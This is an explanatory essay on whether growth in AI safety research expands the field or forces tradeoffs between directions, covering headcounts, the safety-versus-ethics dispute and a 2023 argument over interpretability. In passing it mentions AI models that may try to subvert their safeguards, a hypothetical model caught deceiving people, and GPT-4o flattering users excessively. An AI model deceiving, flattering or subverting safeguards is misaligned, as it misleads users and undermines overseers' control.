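# Does adding researchers to AI safety expand what the field can do, or force choices between research directions?

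## What does it mean to expand the field without a tradeoff?

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend or because people put it to dangerous uses. Definitions differ in breadth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, keeps to technical work against large unintended effects of future systems and leaves out misuse and policy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers, sets governance beside the technical work. On the broader definition the main research directions, meaning lines of work with their own problems and methods, are roughly these:

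- Interpretability: explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
- Alignment training: shaping a model's behaviour during or after training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.
- Scalable oversight: supervising systems whose output people can no longer check directly, for example by having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation: testing whether a model could, say, help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to other machines.
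- Control: getting useful work out of a model on the assumption that it may be trying to subvert its safeguards.
- Robustness and safeguards: making models, and the filters around them, hold up against users who try to trick them into harmful output.
- Agent foundations: the mathematics and philosophy of goal-directed systems.
- Governance: designing company policies, technical standards, laws and treaties.

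Other people divide the field differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts several training methods under "value learning". Arb Research's survey splits the technical part of the field alone into dozens of agendas.

People in the field also disagree about which of these directions matters most. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them which research direction or other activity would do most to reduce existential risk. Interpretability, evaluations and governance research drew the most enthusiasm, but McLean found the field more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. The sample was small and leaned towards people he could easily reach. The split had hardly closed by August 2026, when NDTV Profit's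 *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* described a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash.

One response to this disagreement is that it doesn't need to be settled, because research directions do not draw on one fixed pool of people and money, and one can grow without shrinking another. Someone who leaves theoretical physics for interpretability was probably never going to draft legislation, and a foundation that pays her out of its science budget takes no money from a policy institute. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a similar argument in 2018 about work on long-term risks and work on present harms. If this view is right, quarrels over whose problem comes first may do some damage, since they can put off people who would have joined either side.

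Others answer that a growing pool is still a limited one. Experienced researchers have limited time to guide juniors, readers have limited attention, and the physicist has one career, which she could have spent on evaluations. Nobody knows which direction will turn out to matter, which makes the choice harder but doesn't make the options equally good. If researchers and funders don't rank the options, the division of people and money between them will depend on fashion, or on which funder replied first.

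### Terms and a worked example

Both claims can be true at once, and two terms from economics help show how. Suppose there are two directions, A and B, and let (a, b) be a year's progress on each. A combination is on the *frontier* if the field can reach it with the resources available and cannot reach another with at least as much progress on both directions and more on one. The field faces a *tradeoff* when it can make more progress on one direction only by accepting less on another.

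A resource is *fungible* if it moves from one use to another with little loss, as money usually does. Trained specialists often are not fungible. The *opportunity cost* of someone's time or money is the value of its best alternative use. *Marginal value* is what one more researcher, hour or dollar adds, and it can differ a good deal from the average. If ten researchers produce ten units in total and an eleventh raises the total to 10.3, the marginal value is 0.3 while the average is still above 0.9. A *binding constraint* is the resource whose shortage currently limits output. For example, a laboratory with idle researchers and no free computers gains very little from hiring another researcher.

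Suppose that a field has six specialists who can do only A and four who can do only B, and that each produces one unit a year. The field can produce at most six units of A and four of B a year. It can't get more B by giving up some A, so its whole frontier is that single point. Deciding which problem is more important wouldn't change what any of these specialists should work on.

Five newcomers arrive who can do either A or B. If x of them choose A, the field produces 6 + x units of A and 9 − x units of B. The frontier is now the line from (11, 4), where all five choose A, to (6, 9), where all five choose B. Every point on that line has at least six units of A and at least four of B, so neither group of specialists has lost anything. The frontier has moved outward, which is what the first claim means.

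But the second claim also holds, because a newcomer who spends a year on A gives up the unit of B they could have produced instead. How much this matters depends on what the units are worth. If a unit of B does twice as much good as a unit of A, five newcomers add 5 by working on A and 10 by working on B, counting in units of A. Any split between A and B is better than having no newcomers, but choosing B over A adds another 5, as much as the entire gain from A. Someone who looks only at the outward shift will be content with the first 5. If the two units are worth the same, every split is equally good and the newcomers may as well follow their interests.

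So far, the newcomers have used none of the field's existing resources. If each one instead needs a fifth of an A specialist's year in supervision, whichever direction they choose, five newcomers use up one full specialist-year. A then starts from five units instead of six.

| Newcomers who choose A | Progress (A, B) without supervision costs | Progress (A, B) when A specialists supervise |
|---|---|---|
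| 0 | (6, 9) | (5, 9) |
| 1 | (7, 8) | (6, 8) |
| 2 | (8, 7) | (7, 7) |
| 3 | (9, 6) | (8, 6) |
| 4 | (10, 5) | (9, 5) |
| 5 | (11, 4) | (10, 4) |

If all five choose B, the field ends at (5, 9). Total output rises from 10 units to 14, but A's output falls. The A specialists who complain that the newcomers hurt their direction would then be right, and so would the B specialists who welcome them for raising the total.

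One newcomer working on A is enough to make up the loss. In general, if each newcomer uses up a share s of a year of A specialists' time, A's output won't fall as long as at least a share s of the newcomers join A. With s at one fifth, that means one newcomer in five. This rule assumes that a newcomer produces as much as a specialist. If newcomers produce half as much at first, two in five have to join A. The frontier has moved outward in the supervision case too, because the field can now reach points such as (7, 7) that beat the old position on both counts, although it can also end up at (5, 9), which does not. An outward shift means that every direction could gain, but whether they all do depends on where the newcomers go.

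The loss may also be brief. If newcomers need supervision only in their first year, A loses one unit in that year only, and the field is at (6, 9) from the second year on. If a new group joins every year, the loss recurs every year.

### What "no tradeoff" requires

The example involved no losses because it assumed several conditions that may not hold in real fields. The first is that the five newcomers came from a separate pool of people, outside the field, who would otherwise have produced neither A nor B. Suppose instead that all five were on their way to A when a recruitment drive for B won them over. The field ends up at (6, 9) instead of (11, 4), which is a move along the frontier rather than an expansion. An ordinary comparison with the year before would hide this, because the field went from (6, 4) to (6, 9), so A appears to have held steady while B grew. The loss is visible only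 in comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which statistics on the size of a field do not record.

To avoid a tradeoff, newcomers' salaries must also come from a separate pool of money. If one donor pays for ten salaries and will not pay for an eleventh, the field can hire a newcomer only by letting a specialist go, so five newcomers do not increase the total. If they replace five A specialists and work on B, the field moves from (6, 4) to (1, 9). Newcomers avoid this tradeoff if they bring their own funding or attract a donor who would otherwise have given to something outside AI safety.

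The remaining condition is that there is enough of the inputs both directions share, such as supervision, computing power and readers' attention. If a fifth of the A specialists' year had been free, they could have supervised the newcomers without doing less work on A. By many accounts, AI safety already has too little supervision to meet this condition.

When all of this holds, newcomers take nothing from the people already there, but they still face a choice themselves if they can do either kind of work. That choice disappears only if they are as specialised as the people they join. For example, five newcomers who can only do B move the frontier from the point (6, 4) to the point (6, 9), with no line of options to choose from. Even then, whoever paid to find and train them could perhaps have paid to find five people for A instead, so the opportunity cost falls on the funder rather than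 the researchers.

"No tradeoff" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that existing directions lose nothing when others join, which can be true of a whole field for years. The stronger meaning is that nobody has to compare the uses of a person or a dollar, which is true only if people cannot switch directions and nobody could have spent the money elsewhere.

### How large the field is, and how fast it grows

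By one compiler's estimates, AI safety grew by roughly 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, from about 400 to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one person employed full time). The 2025 total comes from the most detailed public headcount, dated September 2025, and includes about 600 FTEs on technical safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, there were about 300 FTEs on technical safety and 100 on non-technical work.

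The compiler listed every safety organisation he could find through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output to guess how many people at each worked on safety. The largest technical entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. Most entries have ten or fewer.

Readers soon found errors in the count. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and a revision lowered the number of active technical FTEs from 620 to 604. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was listed at 10, but a staff member said the number was about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed at 25, but someone there thought that perhaps only a quarter of its work should be included.

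The growth rate is less certain than the total because the data are biased in two opposite ways. To draw a curve back to 2010, the compiler gave each organisation its present size from the year of its founding. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, which the compiler accepts is probably too high. Inflated early figures flatten the curve, which helps explain why the fitted growth rate for technical FTEs is only 21 per cent a year. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals, on the other hand, overstates growth, because the 2025 list is broader. Twelve of the non-technical organisations on the first version of that list, with 123 of its 489 FTEs between them, already existed in 2022 but do not appear by name in the earlier count. Better searching therefore explains some of the apparent growth, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way, since large bodies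 such as the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office did not exist in 2022.

The headcount may leave out as many people as it includes. It counts people at organisations known for safety work, so it misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on the same problems under another name. It also largely misses the teams at AI companies that adjust models after their initial training. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 FTEs do this kind of alignment work "in some sense", whereas the headcount includes a combined 90 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of this work also makes commercial products more useful, so people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it safety research. One reader noticed that each new edition of the headcount had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the current total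 might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to have been published, and someone who reviewed the field's hiring needs in April 2026 was still asking for one. Conference papers offer a more recent measure. In a dataset released in 2026, a language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, by title and abstract. It classified 9 papers as safety research for 2019, 48 for 2022 and 744 for 2025. The count for 2026 is already 999, or 8.3 per cent of accepted papers, with NeurIPS still to come. The boundary of "safety" is fuzzy here too, and researchers may now use the word more freely, but the number of papers has risen twentyfold since 2022, so the field has probably grown even if much of the rise is relabelling.

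The same data are relevant to the condition about separate pools of people. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, the compilers found such a connection for 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve, and they estimate that they miss about a tenth of affiliations. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to come from machine-learning researchers outside the organisations that the headcount covers. Had they not written these papers, many of them would presumably have written about something other than safety, as the first claim requires.

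Growth in the total doesn't show whether any single direction grew, though. The 2025 headcount lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, with ten FTEs in agent foundations until 2024. From 2024 it lists none there and five under advocacy. The other agent-foundations groups on the list have eight FTEs in total, so the direction lost its largest team while the field was growing. Nothing in the figures suggests that newcomers elsewhere were the cause, and the institute may have changed its mind about what was worth doing.

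## Does work on long-term risks take resources from present harms?

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and bad working conditions. Many of them say concern about advanced AI takes resources from their subject. Their complaint became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

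The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and the four researchers who wrote the paper objected within days. In a reply on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group on AI's social effects, they agreed with some of the recommendations but criticized "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of systems in use. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a moral priority.) They said these harms included the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

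That June, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debate about risk, quotes and responds to this plea. The worry predates the pause letter. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might distract from pressing issues.

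This debate mixes two claims. The first is that extinction by AI is too speculative to deserve much effort. The second is that work on extinction causes less effort to go to present harms. Only the second claim concerns a tradeoff, and someone who takes extinction seriously could still accept it. Roytburg and Miller (2025) list talent, funding and attention as the resources in dispute in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

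### Krakovna's reply of 2018

Five years before the pause letter, Victoria Krakovna asked whether the two kinds of work compete for each of the same three resources (*Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, 2018).

She argued that much of the money for work on advanced AI came from donors who cared specifically about that problem, such as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk. They would probably not have paid for safety work that applied only to present systems, so their gifts did not reduce its funding. The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants even included some projects on AI's economic and legal effects. She described the two sources of funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

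She thought the field of advanced AI safety was still so small that the "brain drain" into it was negligible. People also had different motives, with those who care mainly about social justice more likely to work on algorithmic bias and those who care mainly about the long-term future more likely to work on superintelligence.

Media attention was the exception. Journalists had mostly written alarmist pieces about Terminators, which led some AI researchers to dismiss the risk without encountering the real arguments for it. Krakovna said she would be very happy if the media dropped superintelligence altogether and wrote about the safety and ethics of today's systems. If she was right about the coverage, she was conceding little, since her own side would have benefited from an end to those stories.

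She also saw benefits that the two kinds of work could share. Interpretability and research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model err) matter for both present and future systems.

Krakovna's argument about money and talent is a judgement about what donors and researchers would otherwise have done, and she gave no figures to support it. It was easy to believe in 2018, when there were few donors and researchers, but there are many more of both now.

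### Money and people since 2018

In 2023, when fears of extinction filled the news, private giving still looked much as she described it. An AI governance researcher collected grant records late that year. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $0.1 million a year under a 2021 grant, and in August 2023 it committed about $0.4 million a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $0.3 million a year to $0.55 million. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. The records contain no sign that money was moving away from this work. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the alarm, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given without it.

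Krakovna's premise fits governments and companies less well. Her donors each had one interest, whereas a government pays for both kinds of work from the same taxes, and a single minister may decide between them. A company can move a salary from a team that tests models for bias to one that tests them for knowledge of weapons. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report that some researchers say companies penalised them for raising present harms, and that the same companies now invest in long-term concerns, or at least say they care about them. If money did move, that would be a transfer within one budget. Bristow and colleagues drew on press articles, blogs and social media, which can show that people hold this grievance but not how much money moved.

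As for talent, AI safety now employs enough people for a brain drain to matter, if there is one. In the conference data described earlier, the three main machine-learning conferences have accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 so far. By comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 937 papers in the entire proceedings of FAccT, one of the two largest AI ethics conferences, from 2018 to July 2025. Ethics papers appear at the machine-learning conferences too, so these counts don't show which field is larger.

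Roytburg and Miller's study offers some evidence on whether AI safety and AI ethics draw on the same people. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They counted 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers.

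They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The share would have been around half if the pure authors had chosen partners at random. This supports Krakovna's view that the two problems attract different people.

However, the 83.1 per cent covers fewer people than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. Those shares imply 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every one across the divide. That puts 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations within one side, which is 83.1 per cent. The three figures are therefore consistent only if the calculation excludes collaborations with mixed authors, who make up 51.0 per cent of the network.

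So half of the authors who published repeatedly had touched on both subjects. That figure overstates the overlap, because a single paper with a keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed. The two groups do overlap, but this doesn't mean that half the field could switch subjects immediately. Neither percentage measures a brain drain from ethics to safety, because one label for an author's whole record can't show whether they stopped publishing on ethics when they took up safety.

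### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

Krakovna's remedy for the media conflict required restraint that others did not show. The Future of Life Institute, which republished her essay in 2018, put out the pause letter five years later.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how coverage of AI's existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, affects public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of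 the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

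| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
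| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, and in Study 1 they also slightly raised concern about immediate harms. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

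One estimate points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value falls just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger Study 3 did not repeat the result. Its coefficient and unadjusted P value imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which allows for a small distraction but hardly for one of 0.42 points. Sampling error does not easily explain the gap between the two estimates. It might have arisen because half of Study 2's participants were British, or because each person rated one randomly chosen statement per category instead of all of them. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

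Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the paper. The web essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments don't capture several ways in which attention could still be scarce. Participants can give every harm the highest rating, but newspapers have limited space. Studies 1 and 2 did ask people to rank risks, which is closer to a forced choice, but the published article uses only the ratings to test the distraction claim. An editor who runs a story about extinction may also drop one about biased hiring software, and a comparison with people who saw no headlines doesn't measure that loss. Reading five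 headlines may also have less effect than years of coverage.

Most importantly, public concern differs from a legislator's time or a foundation's budget. A minister can spend a year on extinction risk while voters keep worrying about their jobs, and a foundation can change its priorities without any change in public opinion.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups, which benefit from knowing which messages work. If they are right, campaigners against extreme risks would help their own cause by talking about present harms, which is close to what Krakovna recommended.

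### What the two fields study and where they disagree

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding, but they measured the content of research. They compared 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES, the other main AI ethics conference, with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they gathered from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories from detailed lists of risks and of ways to reduce them.

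Some problems appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered algorithms that manage workers, environmental inequity and people's inability to contest automated decisions, while safety papers covered systems that improve themselves and outsiders who tamper with the reward signals a system learns from. Both fields covered other problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Safety abstracts also grew more similar to ethics abstracts over the years, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be because AI writing tools made everyone's prose more alike.

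Shared problems are, in one respect, evidence against a tradeoff between work on long-term risks and work on present harms. A better method for finding out why a model reached a decision can help both an auditor looking for discrimination and a safety researcher looking for deception, so one year's work counts towards both directions. But shared problems also mean that the same person could work in either field, and if she uses the method only to study deception, the audit for discrimination is delayed. Greater overlap therefore lets the two fields gain more from each other's results, but also makes her choice between them matter more.

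The study cannot show which effect is larger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and any goals on which the two fields directly conflict. They also divided the papers into two camps from the start by taking ethics papers from ethics conferences and safety papers mainly from safety organisations.

Roytburg and Miller also worry that separate resources would lead to what they call compartmentalised coexistence, in which each field pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only in words. Problems that span both fields can then go unstudied, and one field may rediscover what the other already knows. They add that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels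 at random, so most of the concentration seems to come from a few very well-connected authors, whatever their subject.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about facts. People on the safety side generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. People on the ethics side think this is extremely unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about how to divide resources and whether resources are zero-sum at all. The two sides also differ in values. The safety side tends to favor protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics side tends to put those who already bear the heaviest burdens first.

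This helps explain why Krakovna's argument about donors persuades so few critics. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable AI is close to impossible will see money spent on preventing one as wasted, even if the donor would never have funded anything else. That complaint is about opportunity cost, and pointing out that the two kinds of work draw on separate funds doesn't answer it. People who think the danger is real see the same money as purely additional.

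Bristow and colleagues found that both camps distrust technology companies to police themselves and support many of the same policy proposals. They also found more than two camps, with people who combine views from each. In the paper's abstract, they suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different teams and that researchers test contested claims empirically where they can. Separate teams may well reduce the conflict, but someone still has to decide how many people each team gets.

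### Legislators' time and regulators' budgets

The strongest remaining argument that long-term risks and present harms compete for resources concerns governments, which now make that decision. A parliament can debate only so many bills in a session, and a regulator can pursue only as many cases as it has staff for. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

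Britain's AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to establish such a shift. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

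The government denied that anything had been lost, telling the UK Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the institute's team had always had. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security "from the start". Both had reason to play down the change, and their account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise. But the promise doesn't show that the institute did much work on bias, and if it never did, there was little to displace.

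The new priorities don't fit neatly with the claim that long-term risks distract from present harms either. Kyle's list includes cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, along with chemical and biological weapons. He added that danger might one day come from the models themselves. He wrote that work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. His letter gives no spending figures for the new priorities or for the work on bias, so it doesn't show whether spending on bias fell.

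The case is stronger for the bodies left to handle present harms. When the British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The organisers said bias, misinformation and job losses were better handled through existing international and national processes. In Britain that largely means existing regulators. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI and none has AI as its sole task, according to Computer Weekly. One of the 13, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said it would need more money to take on the government's principles for AI alongside its other work. Local Government Lawyer reports that the commission told the government it had received none. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, the commission and two other regulators were still giving evidence on whether they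 had the resources for the job.

Meanwhile, regulators keep getting new duties. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in July 2026 in which a member pointed out that a cyber security bill would add to the same regulators' load and asked whether they had the skills and resources to cope. If they don't, each new duty delays work on the older ones, and a complaint about a biased hiring system may wait behind a report on a hacked power company.

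None of this shows that fear of extinction caused the shortage. The duty in that example comes from a worry about cyber security, and the Treasury might have given the equality regulator nothing even if nobody had written about superintelligence. Concern about one danger can also help get others onto the agenda. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came after months of warnings about extinction, and it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Two concerns compete less for legislative time when one measure can cover both.

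More researchers would not relieve this shortage. If each field doubled in size and sent Parliament twice as many findings, the same committees would have to read them and the same regulators would have to act on them. Both fields could produce more knowledge and still compete over which findings become law.

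## Can researchers move from one direction to another?

Arguing over which research direction should have more people makes sense only if people can move between directions. If a critic talks someone with no talent for policy out of interpretability, the field loses an interpretability researcher without gaining a policy analyst. But if people can switch with little loss, a neglected direction could have had anyone who works in a crowded one. In the worked example earlier, ten specialists could do only one kind of work and five newcomers could do either. Most real researchers fall between these two groups, so the trade-off between directions depends on how much they lose by moving.

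### The 2023 dispute over interpretability

AI safety researchers argued about this in August 2023, after *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised interpretability, a direction especially popular with newcomers. Charbel-Raphaël taught courses on AI safety and had steered students towards interpretability himself, but he now thought people could probably achieve the same goals more easily without it. For instance, if Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he expected that its researchers would have done so mainly by ordinary prompting. He also doubted the plan of listing every feature in a model (roughly, every concept it represents) and checking each for danger, because a model with a feature for guns may be dangerous or may just be able to recognise a gun.

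Charbel-Raphaël admitted that he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion. He wanted some interpretability research to continue, but objected to the proportion of people working on it. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as hackathons on other technical subjects. He was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability.

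Richard Ngo, who has written career advice for the field, objected that this was the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. He thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of neural networks, but agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

Another commenter defended interpretability because it helps people think about what models are doing. The post's author replied that past work had helped his own understanding, but that the field was short of money. He said interpretability should now be judged by how much one more hour of it would add compared with an hour of other research.

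The commenter replied that research effort can't simply be moved from one direction to another. Interpretability gives quick feedback, has more settled methods than conceptual work and is much easier for machine learning researchers to enter. The scarcest resource might be people who stay excited about a problem, rather than people funders can pay or train. Researchers who never see progress tend to lose interest. The commenter conceded that anyone able to do either kind of work should choose conceptual work, and wanted to make the more important problems easier to get excited about.

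Two of these advantages, quick feedback and settled methods, make interpretability attractive to nearly everyone, but they don't show that the people who choose it would do badly elsewhere. The easier entry from machine learning comes closer to showing that, at least for conceptual work. However, someone who can train and analyze neural networks can probably also build dangerous-capability evaluations or test safeguards. Adversarial training, one of the alternatives Charbel-Raphaël recommended, needs much the same skills. The argument therefore gives reason to expect a barrier between interpretability and theory, but not between interpretability and every other direction.

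The point about motivation is harder to dismiss, because a bored researcher may produce very little. But what excites people can change, as the commenter's own proposal assumes. A popular direction can also discourage people. Charbel-Raphaël described applicants who tried hard to join the interpretability groups at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and lost motivation when the mentors turned them down.

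Ngo rejected the choice between interpretability and conceptual work. He expected the best conceptual work to come from people who also did interpretability or other experiments. If so, the same hour of work can contribute to both. The commenter agreed the two go well together, but thought people capable of both would achieve more if they kept the conceptual questions in mind than if they only ran experiments.

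### When discouraging a direction pays

The remark about money could undercut the non-fungibility argument even if every researcher were too specialised to switch directions, because a funder can often spend the same salary on someone else.

Suppose critics persuade some interpretability researchers, who each produce one unit of interpretability research a year, to stop. A share m of them move to direction B, where each produces q units a year, and the rest leave the field, so each person who stops adds an average of mq units of B a year. The change does more good than harm only if a unit of B is worth more than 1/(mq) units of interpretability research.

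If funders also use the salaries of those who leave to hire new people for B, and each new person produces k units, the threshold falls to 1/(mq + (1 − m)k). The numbers below, including k = 0.8, are invented.

| Who stops doing interpretability | Share who move to B (m) | Output in B (q) | How many times more valuable B must be if salaries are lost | The same if salaries pay for new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
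| Established specialists | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Newcomers who have not yet chosen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| People who would otherwise leave the field | 0.1 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.3 |

When salaries are lost, discouraging specialists is worthwhile only if B is far more valuable, and discouraging people who would leave rather than switch to B is almost never worthwhile. The argument that researchers aren't interchangeable is sound for both groups, but it is weak for undecided newcomers because most of them will do nearly as well in B.

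The three groups look much more alike when their salaries can be used to hire new people. The field even loses slightly less by replacing someone who won't move than by converting a specialist, because the replacement produces 0.8 units and the convert only 0.6. This assumes that capable people are available to work on B once there is money to pay them, and that the donor is willing to fund B. If a donor funds only interpretability, the salary can't be spent on another direction.

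So the two sides disagreed partly about whether money or suitable people were scarcer, and neither gave figures. Which is scarcer can also differ between employers. The post's author had gathered from a conversation at a conference that DeepMind's safety team had a roughly fixed number of places. If that was right, each place given to interpretability was unavailable to other directions, however specialised the person who filled it.

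The thresholds also require a judgement about how valuable interpretability is compared with B. Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, conceded in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer yet. He thought most gains in safety had come from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing sound software. For example, people noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that it had begun to flatter users excessively, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed this without examining the model's internal workings.

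Even so, Potts was reluctant to steer people away from whole areas. He had seen neural networks go from being mocked to being central to AI research, and he worried about the damage he could do by dismissing something that later proved important. His examples show that a low estimate of a direction's value can be badly wrong, which is a reason to keep some researchers in it even when they could all easily move. But his examples are all of neglected areas that succeeded, so they don't show how often such areas succeed.

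### Why newcomers choose interpretability

An organiser of ARENA disputed what the 14 projects showed, saying that participants did them to practise engineering and group work, and that the programme had not originally meant to push for safety topics. The organiser said many chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work on it.

This makes the projects weaker evidence about careers. But it also suggests that newcomers follow the people they meet, so different teachers might have produced a different list of projects. Charbel-Raphaël said he had redirected too many people to interpretability and was trying to correct this. A teacher with that influence could probably draw some students into other directions too.

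Another reader suggested that interpretability was almost the only subject where junior researchers could be productive. The post's author pointed out that MATS offered about a dozen streams, only one of which was interpretability. This shows that mentors offered other work, but not that junior researchers did equally well at it.

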